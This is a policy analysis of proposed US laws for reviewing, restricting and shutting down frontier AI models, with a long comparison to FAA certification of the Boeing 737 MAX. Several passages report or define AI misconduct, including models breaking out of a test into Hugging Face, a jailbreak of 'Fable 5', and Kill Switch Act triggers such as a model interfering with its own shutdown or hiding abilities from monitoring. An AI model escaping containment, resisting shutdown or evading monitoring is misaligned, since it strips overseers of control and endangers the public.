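Josh Gottheimer, a New Jersey Democrat, announced the American AI Security Act in September and introduced it on November 10 with Mike Lawler, a New York Republican. According to MeriTalk, the Commerce Department would write the rules in coordination with the Defense Department, the NSA and others. A developer would have to give the NSA the model, along with information about its training, safety tests and deployment plans, before its first release and again before deploying a substantially modified version. The NSA would look for abilities that could help with serious cyberattacks or with chemical, biological or radiological weapons, whereas the June executive order's benchmark measures only cyber capabilities.

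New Jersey 101.5's *NJ congressman wants AI safety checks before powerful models go public* reports that the NSA could extend its 30-day review only once, by 30 more days. The developer would generally have to carry out the NSA's "recommendations" before deploying the model, so the NSA would be the real approver. If the NSA missed its deadline, approval would return to the developer.

Suppose a developer submits a model on March 1, 2027, which is day 0, and can release it as soon as the review ends.

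| What the NSA does | First possible release |
|---|---|
| Finishes on day 10 with no recommendations | Day 10 (March 11) |
| Takes no extension and never finishes | Day 30 (March 31) |
| Takes the extension and never finishes | Day 60 (April 30) |
| Takes the extension and on day 60 recommends changes that need three weeks of work | Day 81 (May 21) |

The developer waits at most 60 days if the NSA never answers. If it does answer, the wait depends on how long the changes take, and a change big enough to count as a substantial modification might restart the 60 days. The two sides could also disagree about when the 60 days began, since the NSA might say that the developer's file was incomplete. The FDA's voucher program had a similar gap between promised and actual times once companies had to submit data 60 days early.

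Officials settled the Fable and GPT-5.6 cases in 18 and 12 days, so 30 days looks workable for one model at a time. Reviewing submissions from four developers in the same month would be harder. Gottheimer argues that outside testing organizations lack the capacity and security clearances to replace government reviewers. If he is right, nobody could take over if the NSA fell behind, and the models would be released without review.

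Neither account of the bill describes an appeal process. A developer that disputed a recommendation would probably have to sue under the general law on federal agencies, and the evidence against the developer might be classified.

### Emergency orders from the Commerce Secretary

The *FRONTIER Act* (2026) is a U.S. House bill by Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat. Developers would still decide on their own releases, but the Secretary of Commerce could suspend or restrict a model that presents an "imminent catastrophic risk". That means a present or impending risk that the model will materially contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. It would have to do so in one of a few listed ways, such as helping somebody build a weapon or evading its developer's control. The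 Secretary's power would also cover development and internal use, so it could have applied to the OpenAI models that broke out of a test in July.

The Secretary can first issue a provisional order based on a preliminary determination. Before doing so, he must give the developer notice and a chance to fix the problem and be heard, unless the danger is too immediate, in which case he must explain that in writing. The developer then has 10 days to request a hearing, and the Secretary must hold it and rule within 30 days of the request. The provisional order lapses after at most 45 days. To continue the restriction, the Secretary must replace it with a final order, which requires a full written finding and lasts 90 days. He can renew a final order any number of times, but each renewal requires a new finding based on the facts at that time. A provisional order and one final order could therefore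 keep a model off the market for up to 135 days before a renewal is needed, whereas emergency declarations for medicines have no such limit.

If the Secretary had used this procedure against Fable 5 on June 12, Anthropic would have received a document describing the danger, the conditions for lifting the order and any corrective action that would end the risk. Congress would have received a copy within three days. Anthropic's main defense, that other public models could find the same software flaws, might have failed because the bill excludes information that people can get elsewhere only if the source is something other than a foundation model. When the Secretary lifted the order, he would have had to publish his reasons for thinking the risk had fallen, subject to redactions.

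Apart from certain constitutional claims, Anthropic still could not have challenged the order in court, because courts cannot review a provisional order until a final order replaces it, and the Fable controls ended on day 18. Until then, a developer could appeal only through the hearing, which the Secretary or an officer he chooses would conduct. The Secretary would have to show his evidence and bear the burden of proof, but the developer would be asking him to admit a mistake within weeks of making it. After a final order, the developer could sue in the federal district court in Washington, which would overturn the order only if it was unlawful or arbitrary.

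The bill would create an under secretary for AI security, whom the Secretary must consult but can overrule. The Secretary must also prepare a technical assessment before making a full finding, but only if he has already published relevant methods, so a Secretary who never published any would be exempt.

Outside auditors would supply some of the warnings. Developers with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI development spending over three years would have to hire a licensed verification organization. According to the *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan, an organization that finds an imminent catastrophic risk would have to refer it to the Secretary within 72 hours. Auditors could lose their licenses for poor work, but disaster victims could sue them only for willful misconduct, which would be very hard to prove.

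The FRONTIER Act is also meant to prevent another improvised shutdown. Its emergency orders would be the only way for any federal official, including the president, to restrict a frontier model because of an imminent catastrophic risk. But an official who cited a lesser danger or a foreign-policy reason could argue that the clause did not apply. The June letter to Anthropic cited emerging technology and military intelligence, so a careful lawyer might well try to send a similar one.

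### A shutdown after an incident

The *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026) would require large AI companies to maintain the ability to shut down their models. U.S. Representatives Ted Lieu (D-CA) and Nathaniel Moran (R-TX) introduced it on July 23. *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch* (2026), from Lieu's office, describes a power to slow or shut down any system that can cause catastrophic harm, but the bill's text is narrower. It requires the Secretary of Homeland Security, acting through the head of CISA, to determine that an incident has already occurred and to consult the Commerce Secretary and the Director of National Intelligence.

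Under the bill, an incident can be unintended conduct that kills at least 10 people or causes at least $100 million in economic damage. A model interfering with its own shutdown, hiding its abilities from monitoring, or pursuing a goal nobody intended can also count. Fable would not have qualified in June, because researchers had found a jailbreak but nobody had shown that the model had done any of these things. The Hugging Face break-in is a closer case. It began in a test, and the bill excludes structured testing. But the bill's definition of red-teaming (adversarial testing for flaws) refers to a controlled environment, which the models had left.

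A company has 48 hours to ask the Secretary to reconsider a shutdown order, which stays in force in the meantime. He has five days to answer, and if he does not, the request fails. The company can also petition the federal appeals court in Washington within 60 days of the order. The order has no end date, and the bill gives a company that fixes the fault after those 60 days no formal way to ask for the order to be lifted. Roll Call's *AI companies would need kill switch under new bipartisan bill* (2026) reports penalties of up to $20 million a day for defying a shutdown order.

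When officials fall behind, Gottheimer's bill allows the model to be released, while Lieu's keeps it switched off. That difference is easy to defend because Lieu's bill applies only after something has gone wrong. The missing end date is harder to defend.

### Anthropic's draft

Anthropic has shared its own draft bill with members of Congress. Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026), a law firm's summary, explains that only the Commerce Department could act against a model, and only by asking a federal judge in Washington to halt it. The draft would bar all other federal agencies from suspending a model. Commerce would have to show a foreseeable, near-term risk that a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping its developer's control would cause more than $1 billion in damage, or kill or seriously injure more than 50 people. Outside evaluators registered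 with Commerce would have 72 hours to report an imminent risk of this kind.

The law would regulate Anthropic, which wrote the draft. The government had taken two of the company's models offline a few months earlier, and each of these limits would make that harder to do again. Anthropic would also benefit from a clause overriding some state laws on risk disclosure, outside evaluation and incident reporting.

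Going to a judge is still a good idea, as it is for live face recognition in Europe. The drawback is that the model would stay on sale while Commerce prepared its case. Federal judges can issue temporary orders within hours, but they usually want to see evidence. If lawyers had needed to file in court in June, they might have delayed the shutdown by a few days or learned that afternoon how strong their case was.

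### Audits without an approver

In June, Obernolte and Trahan published an earlier and much longer discussion draft, the U.S. House of Representatives' *The Great American AI Act* (2026). Under the draft, licensed private organizations would check whether developers follow the law and whether their safety frameworks are adequate. Tech Times' *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (2026) reports that the largest developers would face these audits twice a year. FedScoop's *Bipartisan 'Great American AI Act' draft proposes new federal AI governance framework* reports that the draft would also establish CAISI, the Commerce Department's AI testing center, in law and give it $100 million a year for three years. CAISI would evaluate systems and write voluntary standards. Neither article describes an official who could approve or refuse a release.

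| Proposal | Who recommends | Who decides | How long it may last | When time runs out | Who hears an appeal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| American AI Security Act | The NSA | In effect the NSA, because the developer must generally follow its recommendations | 30 days, plus a possible 30 | The developer may release | No route in the published accounts |
| FRONTIER Act | Licensed outside verifiers and an under secretary for AI security | The Secretary of Commerce | 45 days for a provisional order, then 90 days at a time | The restriction lapses | The Secretary or his hearing officer, then federal courts in Washington |
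| AI Kill Switch Act | CISA, with two other officials consulted | The Secretary of Homeland Security | No limit | The order stands, and an unanswered petition fails | The same Secretary, and the federal appeals court in Washington |
| Anthropic's draft | Registered outside evaluators | A federal judge, if Commerce asks | No period in the published summary | Presumably the model stays available until the judge rules | Presumably a higher court |
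| Great American AI Act (draft) | Licensed outside auditors | The developer | Audits twice a year | No deadline for release | No government decision on release to appeal |

The two auditing bills and Anthropic's draft also make paid outsiders the main source of evidence. The penalties in all these bills fall on developers. An official who shuts down a harmless model, or ignores a dangerous one, would face questions from Congress and perhaps a court ruling against the decision.

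### De Mooy's tests

In August, AI policy consultant Michelle De Mooy wrote a list of tests for the government's secret framework that apply equally well to these bills. In *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer*, De Mooy (2026) accepts that security review before release is reasonable in principle, and asks whether a developer, a customer or a member of Congress could find out how it works.

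De Mooy's first test is whether the trigger for review is published, so that developers can predict whether the government will review a model before they finish training it. She points out that export rules long stated, in bits, the strength of encryption they covered, while the government kept its assessment methods secret. The obvious equivalent for AI is the amount of computing used in training, and the FRONTIER Act sets its threshold at 10²⁶ operations. De Mooy would use such a number only to select models for closer review, because companies can stay just under it, better algorithms make it obsolete, and cheap further training can add dangerous abilities.

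She also wants a limit on how long the government can hold a model, with release as the default when that time ends. To hold a model longer, the government would have to name a legal power and state its basis. Each review should end in one of a short list of outcomes, from release to restriction, with written reasons tied to published standards. A developer whose model is restricted should get an explanation of the evidence, a way to have the restriction lifted, and an appeal to a different government authority.

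The American AI Security Act has the time limit and the default, and its trigger would be public if Commerce included it in regulations. Published accounts of the bill mention neither written reasons nor an appeal. The FRONTIER Act does well on reasons and time limits, but its first appeal goes to the official who issued the order. The Kill Switch Act states its triggers in detail but fails on time limits. It requires the Secretary to explain his determination to Congress but not to the company.

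De Mooy's default to release is the most debatable of her tests. An unfinished review is no evidence that a model is safe, and a model that took longer than usual to assess may be more dangerous than average. The default is much easier to accept if somebody else can still stop the model. Gottheimer's review and the FRONTIER Act's emergency orders would therefore work well together, since Commerce could act on whatever the NSA had found by day 60. Congress would have to adjust the wording, because the FRONTIER Act would let another law authorize conditions on a release over an imminent catastrophic risk only if that law expressly referred to the Act's section on emergency orders.

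She also wants the government to publish at least yearly statistics on how many models it reviewed, how long the reviews took and what it decided, plus prompt notice of any restriction. If officials failed to report, they would have to notify an inspector general or Congress, and repeated failures would end the program unless Congress renewed it. None of the bills goes that far, although the FRONTIER Act would require a report to Congress every six months on emergency orders.

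### Courts and a congressional override

The Center for American Progress wants any temporary power to restrict a model to come with disclosure and court review, and it suggests adding a congressional override. It describes the FRONTIER and Kill Switch bills as early attempts at some of this. Both bills allow court review, but neither has an override.

A congressional override would be difficult to design. In *INS v. Chadha* (1983), the Supreme Court held that Congress cannot cancel an executive decision without sending the measure to the president. A president who had restricted a model could therefore veto a measure releasing it, and Congress would need two-thirds of both houses to override the veto. A restriction that expired unless Congress voted to extend it would avoid this problem, because the president would need Congress's votes to keep it in place. Few members would want to vote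 on whether an AI model is safe, but the officials who now decide are also reluctant to make that judgment.

### The case against approval in advance

Turner Loesel, a policy analyst at the James Madison Institute, a Florida think tank, opposes any approval before release. Loesel (2026) wrote *Washington Doesn't Need Beijing's AI Playbook* in May, when the White House was still considering the review. He argues that government checkpoints expand over time, citing China, which began by requiring platforms to register their algorithms in 2022 and extended its rules to generative AI a year later. Regulators then started withholding approval until a model's answers suited them politically, which by his account turned a registration rule into a license.

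Loesel expects the same temptation in Washington. An official who can hold up a company's revenue can make demands of it. The official might begin by asking for safeguards against cyber weapons, and a later administration might ask why the model disagrees with federal policy. The Center for American Progress, which wants more regulation than Loesel does, shares this fear and finds it easy to imagine officials secretly demanding changes to what a model says as a condition of its release.

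Loesel would rely on voluntary testing by CAISI, with companies sharing models that have new abilities a few weeks early. That system existed in June and did not stop the Commerce Department from shutting down Fable. Officials acted without an approval law, so not having one does not protect companies from political pressure. His argument is stronger against a broad approval power than a narrow one, and it favors limiting the power to a narrow list of dangers that officials could not stretch to cover political opinions.

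An act of Congress would settle whether a president has the constitutional power to create an approval system alone, but not whether requiring approval before release violates the First Amendment, which protects freedom of speech. American courts are especially hostile to rules that require permission before publication.

Courts have not settled whether releasing a model counts as speech. In *Junger v. Daley* (2000), a case about export controls on encryption programs, a federal appeals court held that the First Amendment protects computer source code. A model's weights are harder to defend as speech, because nobody reads billions of numbers to learn an idea. But the model's answers are ordinary text, and a rule against certain answers looks more like a rule about content. The government would reply that it is regulating what the model can do, such as breaking into a hospital network.

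If courts did treat the review as censorship, its constitutionality would depend heavily on its procedure. In *Freedman v. Maryland* (1965), the Supreme Court struck down a state system for approving films. The Court held that a censor must bear the burden of proof and must, within a short fixed time, either approve a film or go to court, where a judge must promptly make the final decision. The Court later held in *Thomas v. Chicago Park District* (2002) that permit rules unrelated to content do not need all these safeguards.

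Anthropic's draft is closest to the film case because it requires the government to go to court and persuade a judge. The American AI Security Act sets a fixed time limit, but the published accounts do not identify who would go to court. The FRONTIER Act may be the most open to legal challenge. During a provisional order, a developer can claim in court that the law itself, or the Secretary's authority under it, is unconstitutional. A claim that a particular order violated the developer's freedom of speech might have to wait up to 45 days for a final order, and if the Secretary lets the provisional order lapse, a court might never hear the claim.

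### After the November elections

Democrats won both houses of Congress in November, with majorities of at least 259 to 173 in the House and 56 to 44 in the Senate (Lau, Frame and colleagues, *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*, 2026). President Trump can still veto a bill. If every member voted, Democrats would need about 31 Republicans in the House and 11 in the Senate to override him. An ordinary bill usually needs 60 votes in the Senate, so Democrats would need four Republicans there. Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026) sees openings in the support from both parties but considers the scope and timing of any law uncertain.

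Unless Congress passes them first, the three introduced bills will expire when its current term ends on January 3, 2027, and their sponsors would have to reintroduce them. The American AI Security Act is before the House Energy and Commerce and Intelligence committees. Gottheimer has said the next Congress could legislate on areas including national security and accountability for rogue AI agents.

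The FRONTIER Act, H.R. 9925, was sent to two House committees when it was introduced on July 23, according to LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026). By mid-November it had 11 co-sponsors from both parties. Lau and colleagues cite a Politico report that Trahan is rewriting the bill and may go ahead without Obernolte, its Republican author, who has not agreed to the changes. The new version would override only weaker state laws and would add disclosure and audit rules for AI systems that help build their successors. The reported changes would not change the Secretary's emergency power.

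Lieu plans to push the Kill Switch Act in the new Congress. His co-sponsor Moran co-chairs a new AI Safety and Innovation Caucus, which wants to look into AI incidents quickly and inform Congress's response. Caucuses are informal and cannot compel anyone to testify, so the committees would still have to summon the officials and companies involved.

Anthropic's text was still a private draft when Baker Botts described it on November 5. A House Democratic commission on AI rejected the draft Great American AI Act within hours of its release. That longer draft continues mainly through the FRONTIER Act, which the Washington Examiner's *Bipartisan AI oversight bill introduced in House* describes as the legislative text for one part of it.

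Other members want to create a new agency rather than give an existing department a new power. Bernie Sanders in the Senate and Greg Casar in the House introduced a bill in September that would ban the release of superintelligent AI and pause advanced development until Congress had set up a federal safety agency. Abdul El-Sayed, a Democrat newly elected to the Senate from Michigan, has also proposed an independent agency. A president would find it harder to direct an independent agency than the Commerce Department. But the agency would take years to staff, and until then the Sanders bill would keep advanced development on hold by default.

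## Companies and agencies as approvers

If Congress passed one of these bills, officials or judges would take over some decisions that AI companies now make alone. Agencies and companies differ in their legal power, their incentives, who can question them, their liability and their freedom to delegate. Aviation is a mixed case. A regulator delegated approval power to the company it regulated, and 346 people died in two crashes of the aircraft approved this way.

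### Legal power

An agency can waive only the rules the law allows it to waive. The clause in Directive 3000.09 that lets the deputy secretary of defense waive the senior review of an autonomous weapon does not let him skip the weapon's tests. The FDA may authorize an unapproved vaccine under section 564 only after the Health Secretary makes a declaration. Two senior FDA officials reportedly refused to sign approvals under the voucher program because they doubted its legality.

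If the law is silent about a new kind of product, a company is free to sell it and an agency generally has no power to act. OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra without citing any legal provision because no federal law required it to ask for permission. Anthropic restricted Mythos to 12 companies on its own authority. Commerce Secretary Lutnick, however, needed a legal basis to take Fable 5 offline, and lawyers still dispute the one he chose.

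Agencies do test the limits of their powers, as the FDA did when it started the vouchers without asking Congress, but an opponent can then argue that the official exceeded the statute. Someone who objects to a company's release often has nothing comparable to cite. When Anthropic narrowed its security standard before releasing Claude Opus 4, it was changing its own rule. An agency relaxing a binding regulation would normally have to propose the change, take public comments and give reasons that a court could review. California can fine a developer for breaking its published framework, but the developer can avoid a violation by amending the framework first, though it must publish a justification for any material change.

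### Incentives

The earlier formula for the two errors assumed an approver who counts everybody's benefits and harms. Real approvers receive only some of the benefits and bear only some of the harms. Suppose that releasing a harmful product would do 300 units of damage and withholding a useful one would do 100. Release makes sense for the public if the chance that the product is harmful is below 25 percent.

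A company might collect 40 of those 100 units as revenue and market position, and expect to lose 30 of the 300 through lawsuits and departing customers. It then expects to gain from release if the chance of harm is below 40/(40 + 30), or about 57 percent. An official earns nothing from the release. If he expects 5 units of blame for a delay and 60 for a visible disaster, he would approve only if the chance of harm is below 5/(5 + 60), or about 8 percent. An emergency may raise the blame for delay to 60 as well, which would raise his threshold to 50 percent even though the product is no safer.

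These numbers are invented, but the cases fit the pattern. The FDA authorized hydroxychloroquine within days, while the president was promoting it on television. Marine Corps staff let a request for armored vehicles lapse in 2005, when few people outside the service were watching. By 2007, press and congressional attention had made delay the more embarrassing mistake.

Fear of blame can also make a company that would normally favor release more cautious. OpenAI held back GPT-6.1 Astra two months after its models broke into Hugging Face, when another incident would have been very damaging. Agencies can also depend on money from the companies they review, since drug companies' fees pay for much of the FDA's review work. But the FDA keeps the fee even if it turns the drug down, while OpenAI earns nothing from a model it doesn't release.

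### Who can demand an explanation

Four kinds of outsider can question an American agency. Courts can review many of its decisions, and Congress can summon its officials. An inspector general can search its files and interview its staff, as the Pentagon's Inspector General did to reconstruct how the Marines' request for armored vehicles lapsed. Under the Freedom of Information Act, anyone can request its records and sue if the agency refuses.

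All four checks have gaps. Courts can review little of what the FDA does under section 564. The Inspector General's report came more than three years after the request stalled and blamed no individual. Records laws exempt classified material, which helps explain why outsiders still cannot read the government's framework for reviewing frontier models.

A company answers first to its board, which can dismiss the chief executive. OpenAI's board dismissed Sam Altman in November 2023, saying he had not been consistently candid with it. Most of the staff threatened to leave, investors pressed for his return, and he was back within five days. Most of the directors who had removed him then left the board. The board had the formal power to dismiss him, but the staff and investors it depended on did not accept its decision.

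Shareholders and customers have less formal power over a release. Amazon, one of Anthropic's largest investors, told the company about Fable's jailbreak, but the model stayed on sale until the government acted. Customers can leave, but they rarely see the evidence they need to decide. Other people, such as the patients of a hospital that someone attacks with a model, usually have to wait until they can sue.

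A lawsuit can force a company to hand over documents, as California's case against OpenAI may do. But a court normally asks whether the company broke the law or harmed the plaintiff, so a reckless release that happened to turn out well would probably never come before a judge.

### Immunity for emergency medicines

In the invented case, the respiratory test missed one infected child in three. Suppose one of those children goes home untreated and suffers permanent lung damage. Her parents would ordinarily consider suing the manufacturer for negligence, but in the United States the Public Readiness and Emergency Preparedness Act (PREP Act) would probably prevent them from doing so.

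The Health Secretary can invoke the PREP Act when a disease or other threat is, or may credibly become, a public health emergency. According to the Congressional Research Service's *The PREP Act and COVID-19, Part 1* (2022), the resulting immunity protects manufacturers, distributors, the health workers who give the product, the state and local governments that run the program, and the United States. It covers almost any loss connected with the product, from death to business interruption. Products the FDA has authorized under section 564 qualify if the Secretary's declaration covers them.

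The only exception is for willful misconduct that causes death or serious physical injury. The parents would have to prove that the manufacturer acted intentionally to achieve a wrongful purpose, knew it had no justification, and disregarded a risk so great that harm was highly likely to outweigh the benefit. They could sue only in the federal district court in Washington and would need clear and convincing evidence, a higher standard than in most civil cases. Even then, they would lose if the FDA regulated the conduct, unless the Health Secretary or the Attorney General had already taken enforcement action that led to a penalty.

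Before suing, the parents would have to apply to a government compensation program. It can pay medical expenses, lost income and death benefits, but not lawyers' fees or damages for pain and suffering, and no court can review its decisions. The program covers injuries that the product directly caused. Here the virus damaged the child's lungs, so the program would probably refuse the claim. The family could then be unable to sue or get compensation.

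The argument for immunity is that a manufacturer asked to supply millions of people on limited evidence might otherwise decline. This argument is strong at the start of a pandemic, when having no vaccine may kill more people than a flawed one would, but it weakens as evidence accumulates and the manufacturer has time to fix problems. Yet the immunity for COVID-19 products runs until December 31, 2029, as Malone notes in *The PREP Act*, a hostile account of the law. Kyrylenko (2026) reports in *Kennedy Ends Covid EUA Declarations, but PREP Act Shield Remains* that the Health Secretary's decision in June 2026 to end the emergency declarations for these products did not end their immunity. A product that wins ordinary approval could therefore keep its emergency immunity for years.

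The Health Secretary declares the emergency, delegates his power of approval to the FDA, grants the immunity and oversees the compensation program. A family that thinks the department made a mistake therefore has to complain to the department itself. The Secretary is also one of only two officials whose enforcement action can make it possible to sue a manufacturer.

### What an AI developer risks

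AI developers have no equivalent of the PREP Act. Ordinary law on negligence, defective products and consumer protection applies to them, with no general cap on damages. In May 2025 a federal judge in Florida allowed a mother's lawsuit against the chatbot company Character.AI over her son's suicide to proceed, and was willing at that stage to treat the app as a product. The case later settled without a final ruling.

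A developer's financial liability for a large disaster is uncertain. If a criminal tricked a model into helping him break into a hospital, the developer would argue that the criminal caused the damage, or that he could have got the same help elsewhere. The hospital would have to show that the developer was careless, and it might not see the developer's test results until well into the case. A business customer may also have signed a contract that limits what it can claim.

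On October 17, 2026, Jay Clayton, the head of the Super Intelligence Force, said of AI products that hack government or private websites, "If your product does that, you are responsible" (MeriTalk, 2026). He was speaking after reports that Anthropic's agents had submitted 20 incomplete visa applications through the State Department's website during tests. Clayton said the government had immediately told Anthropic to help the affected organizations patch their systems. His task force was also considering mandatory incident reports.

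Jay Clayton told CNBC on September 30, shortly before Trump appointed him AI czar, that existing consumer-protection and product-liability laws could deal with harms from AI, according to Asianet Newsable's *Trump Names Jay Clayton AI Czar, Head Of 'Super Intelligence Force'*. Those laws mostly provide remedies after the damage. They don't identify who inside the company should have approved the release, and a developer could go bankrupt before compensating the victims of a major attack. Clayton's statement is also a policy position, which courts don't have to follow.

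If Fable 5, which the Commerce Department said it had approved, later caused a disaster, the victims could sue Anthropic, but American law generally shields the government from damages claims over such policy judgments. Medical device makers get some legal protection in return for submitting to review. In *Riegel v. Medtronic* (2008), the Supreme Court held that a clause in the device statute blocks most state-law claims that a device's design was unsafe if the FDA has fully approved it. No AI statute has such a clause, so a developer can wait for an official's permission and still bear all the liability.

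### What an approver can delegate

Before a US federal agency puts one of its own computer systems into operation, a senior official must decide whether the risk is acceptable. NIST's *Risk Management Framework for Information Systems and Organizations* (SP 800-37, December 2018) calls this person the authorizing official. Nobody else in the organization can accept the security and privacy risk.

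The authorizing official must personally make and sign the decision, though other people do most of the work. Assessors test the system's protections, the official's representative can run the daily process, and outside contractors may take part. The signed decision includes conditions and normally an expiry date. The agency can drop the expiry date only if its monitoring is good enough to keep the official informed. In federal agencies, only government personnel can be authorizing officials.

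Under a related federal security control, reproduced by the website ATO Pathways, the officials who grant authorization must be federal employees because authorization is "a federal responsibility". This follows a wider principle of American administration that government employees must perform functions too closely tied to the public interest to be left to contractors. The authorizing official accepts risk on behalf of other organizations and the whole country. A contractor's employee in that role would accept risk for people who did not choose him, and his employer might profit from the decision.

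The rule is also practical because the official usually controls the system's budget or runs the work that depends on it, so he can pay for repairs or accept the delay they cause. But his position also gives him a reason to want the system running. NIST therefore has him consult a risk office that looks at the whole organization, and warns in a footnote that authorizing officials may take a narrow view of the risks.

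OpenAI's chief executive may designate someone else to make a release decision and accept the remaining risk. If a federal agency wants to use a new AI model, a government employee has to accept the risk of using it, but the same model can go on sale to millions of people without a government employee accepting the risk.

### The Boeing 737 MAX

A new airliner needs a certificate from the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) before it can carry passengers. The FAA has long let people outside government do part of the checking, because it does not employ enough engineers. In 2019 its acting head told the Senate that doing all the checking itself would take about 10,000 more employees and $1.8 billion.

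When Boeing developed the MAX, an FAA-authorized unit inside the company checked whether designs met the agency's rules. The unit's members, known as authorized representatives, acted for the FAA, but Boeing paid their salaries and managed their careers. A few dozen FAA staff oversaw roughly 1,500 of them.

Boeing was in a hurry because Airbus was selling a more fuel-efficient airliner, the A320neo. The MAX had larger engines than earlier 737s, which affected how it handled in some conditions. To compensate, Boeing added software called MCAS that could push the nose down without a command from the pilots. MCAS relied on one of the aircraft's two angle-of-attack sensors, which measure the angle between the wing and the oncoming air. If that sensor failed, the software could push the nose down repeatedly.

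*The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020), from the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure, presents the findings of an 18-month investigation by Democratic staff. They found that Boeing managers had kept a countdown clock in a conference room to remind employees of the schedule. The program's general manager called it an "excitement generator". Boeing cut 2,000 hours from retesting the aircraft's electronics and rejected a backup speed indicator, partly because it might have required pilots to train in a simulator. In a 2016 company survey, 39 percent of the authorized representatives who responded said they had perceived undue pressure.

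The software's history shows how information failed to reach the FAA:

| Date | What happened | What the FAA learned |
|---|---|---|
| 2012 | A Boeing test pilot took more than 10 seconds to respond to an unexpected activation in a simulator and called the result catastrophic | Nothing from the four authorized representatives who knew, as far as the committee could find |
| June 2013 | Staff planned to describe MCAS as an addition to an existing system, because calling it new might mean more certification work and pilot training | Nothing from the representative who agreed to the plan, as far as the committee could find |
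| December 2015 | A representative asked whether the software was vulnerable to the failure of one sensor | Nothing, because the concern stayed inside Boeing |
| March 2016 | Boeing approved a more powerful version, then asked hours later to remove MCAS from the pilots' manual | The officials who agreed to the removal did not know about the new version until after the first crash |

Federal guidelines assumed that a pilot would react within four seconds, so the 2012 result should have prompted questions. But Boeing had no duty to share it, and the committee conceded that the representatives did not always break FAA rules by staying silent. Stricter enforcement of the existing rules would therefore not have been enough.

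The FAA made its own mistakes. Its managers overruled their technical experts in Boeing's favor on some designs, including lightning protection for the 787. It also let Boeing leave a modern system for ranking cockpit warnings out of the MAX, accepting the argument that installing one would be impractical and expensive. The FAA earned no revenue from the MAX, but its managers dealt with Boeing every day, and until an aircraft crashed, the people most likely to complain about a decision worked at Boeing.

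The FAA certified the Boeing 737 MAX in March 2017. On October 29, 2018, a faulty sensor triggered the plane's MCAS flight-control software more than 20 times on a Lion Air flight from Jakarta, which crashed, killing all 189 people on board. The FAA then estimated that without a fix the fleet could have about 15 more fatal accidents over its lifetime. It issued instructions to pilots and let the aircraft keep flying while Boeing worked on the software. On March 10, 2019, an Ethiopian Airlines MAX crashed, killing 157. The FAA grounded the aircraft three days later, after China, the European Union and Canada had already done so, making it among the last regulators to act.

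Boeing admitted in a 2021 agreement with prosecutors that two of its technical pilots had deceived the FAA about MCAS, and it agreed to pay more than $2.5 billion in penalties and compensation. Prosecutors charged one of the pilots, and a jury acquitted him. Nobody had to sign a statement accepting the risk of relying on one sensor, though the Pentagon's safety standard would have required a signature.

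### The 2020 reform law

Republicans on the committee did not join its report, but in December 2020 both parties supported the Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act. The law still lets the FAA delegate certification work to manufacturers, but the agency must now approve each new member of a company's certification unit, and the company may not interfere with a member's work or contact with the agency. Manufacturers must disclose safety-critical information, including details of systems that can act without a pilot's command. Before delegating work on a critical design feature, the FAA must check the assumptions about how pilots will behave. The law also protects employees who report safety problems.

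Congress gave manufacturers two years to certify any remaining aircraft that, like the MAX, lacked a modern warning system. Two versions of the MAX were still awaiting certification when the time ran out in December 2022, and Congress publicly exempted them on condition that Boeing made other safety improvements to the fleet. The FAA had required less when it granted the original exception.

It is hard to tell how well the reforms have worked. In February 2024, an expert panel created by the law reported that Boeing's reorganization of its certification unit had reduced the opportunities for retaliation but not removed them. A month earlier, a fuselage panel had blown out of a nearly new MAX in flight. That was a manufacturing fault, which the rules on certifying designs would not have caught. In 2019 the FAA had taken back from Boeing the job of issuing each MAX's final safety certificate,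 but in September 2025 it began sharing that job with the company again.

### How far the comparison with AI goes

Clayton himself made the comparison with aviation, telling CNBC that the United States had "promoted both aviation and safety at the same time". The law once required the FAA to do both. In 1996, after a ValuJet crash killed 110 people, Congress removed the duty to promote aviation because critics thought it conflicted with safety. A task force that has to keep America ahead in AI and protect the public from it has the same conflict.

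| | The 737 MAX | A frontier model in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Legal power | Boeing could not sell the aircraft without a certificate | The developer may release the model unless an official finds a way to stop it |
| Pressure to hurry | Airbus's competing aircraft | Other developers' models |
| Forums | The FAA, Congress, accident investigators, prosecutors and courts | The board, assessors the company has invited, and later Congress, prosecutors and courts |
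| Liability | Large settlements with prosecutors, airlines and families | Largely untested for a major disaster |
| Delegation | The FAA lent its power and could take it back | The government has no general approving power to lend |

The strongest parallel between aviation and AI is that the people who know most about the product work for the company that wants to sell it. Boeing's representatives had a formal duty to the FAA, and several still kept quiet. AI company staff who write reports on a model's dangers have no such duty to any agency. The 2020 law protects representatives' contact with the FAA, but Apollo Research has no similar private channel to OpenAI employees whom the company has not approved.

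AI companies and officials can also avoid scrutiny by how they classify a change, as Boeing did when it described MCAS as part of an older system. Under the American AI Security Act, a developer would have a reason to call its changes minor, because substantial ones would require a new review. The 737 MAX case suggests that the regulator should see changes before anyone classifies them.

The comparison with aviation is weaker on standards. Aviation engineers had decades of accident reports and an agreed figure for how quickly a pilot should react, so the committee could compare Boeing's test with that figure. Nobody has an equivalent figure for how long a model's safeguards should withstand an attacker. An FAA for AI would have to write many of its standards while using them. If it delegated the checks to companies before those standards existed, the companies would define what counts as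 safe.

Harm from an AI model could also be harder to trace. Two crashes of the same new type of aircraft within five months were hard to explain away, and flight recorders helped investigators find the cause. A model might contribute to thousands of small frauds or break-ins, each involving a human criminal, without anyone connecting them. But a developer can withdraw a model much faster than regulators grounded about 390 aircraft worldwide. Anthropic switched off Fable for everyone within hours. A mistaken release is therefore easier to stop, provided that the model runs on the company's own servers and somebody notices the harm.

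## Whether one accountable approver reduces delay and ad hoc risk-taking

When an approval process is muddled, reformers tend to propose putting one body in charge. GAO wanted a single focal point for the Pentagon's urgent requests, and Hegseth gave each of his AI projects a single accountable leader. Supporters expect one accountable approver to decide sooner and improvise less. Either could happen without the other, and both depend on what the approver does. The FAA, for example, was the only American body that could certify the 737 MAX, but it approved the aircraft without learning what Boeing's staff knew about the software.

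### Three meanings of a single body

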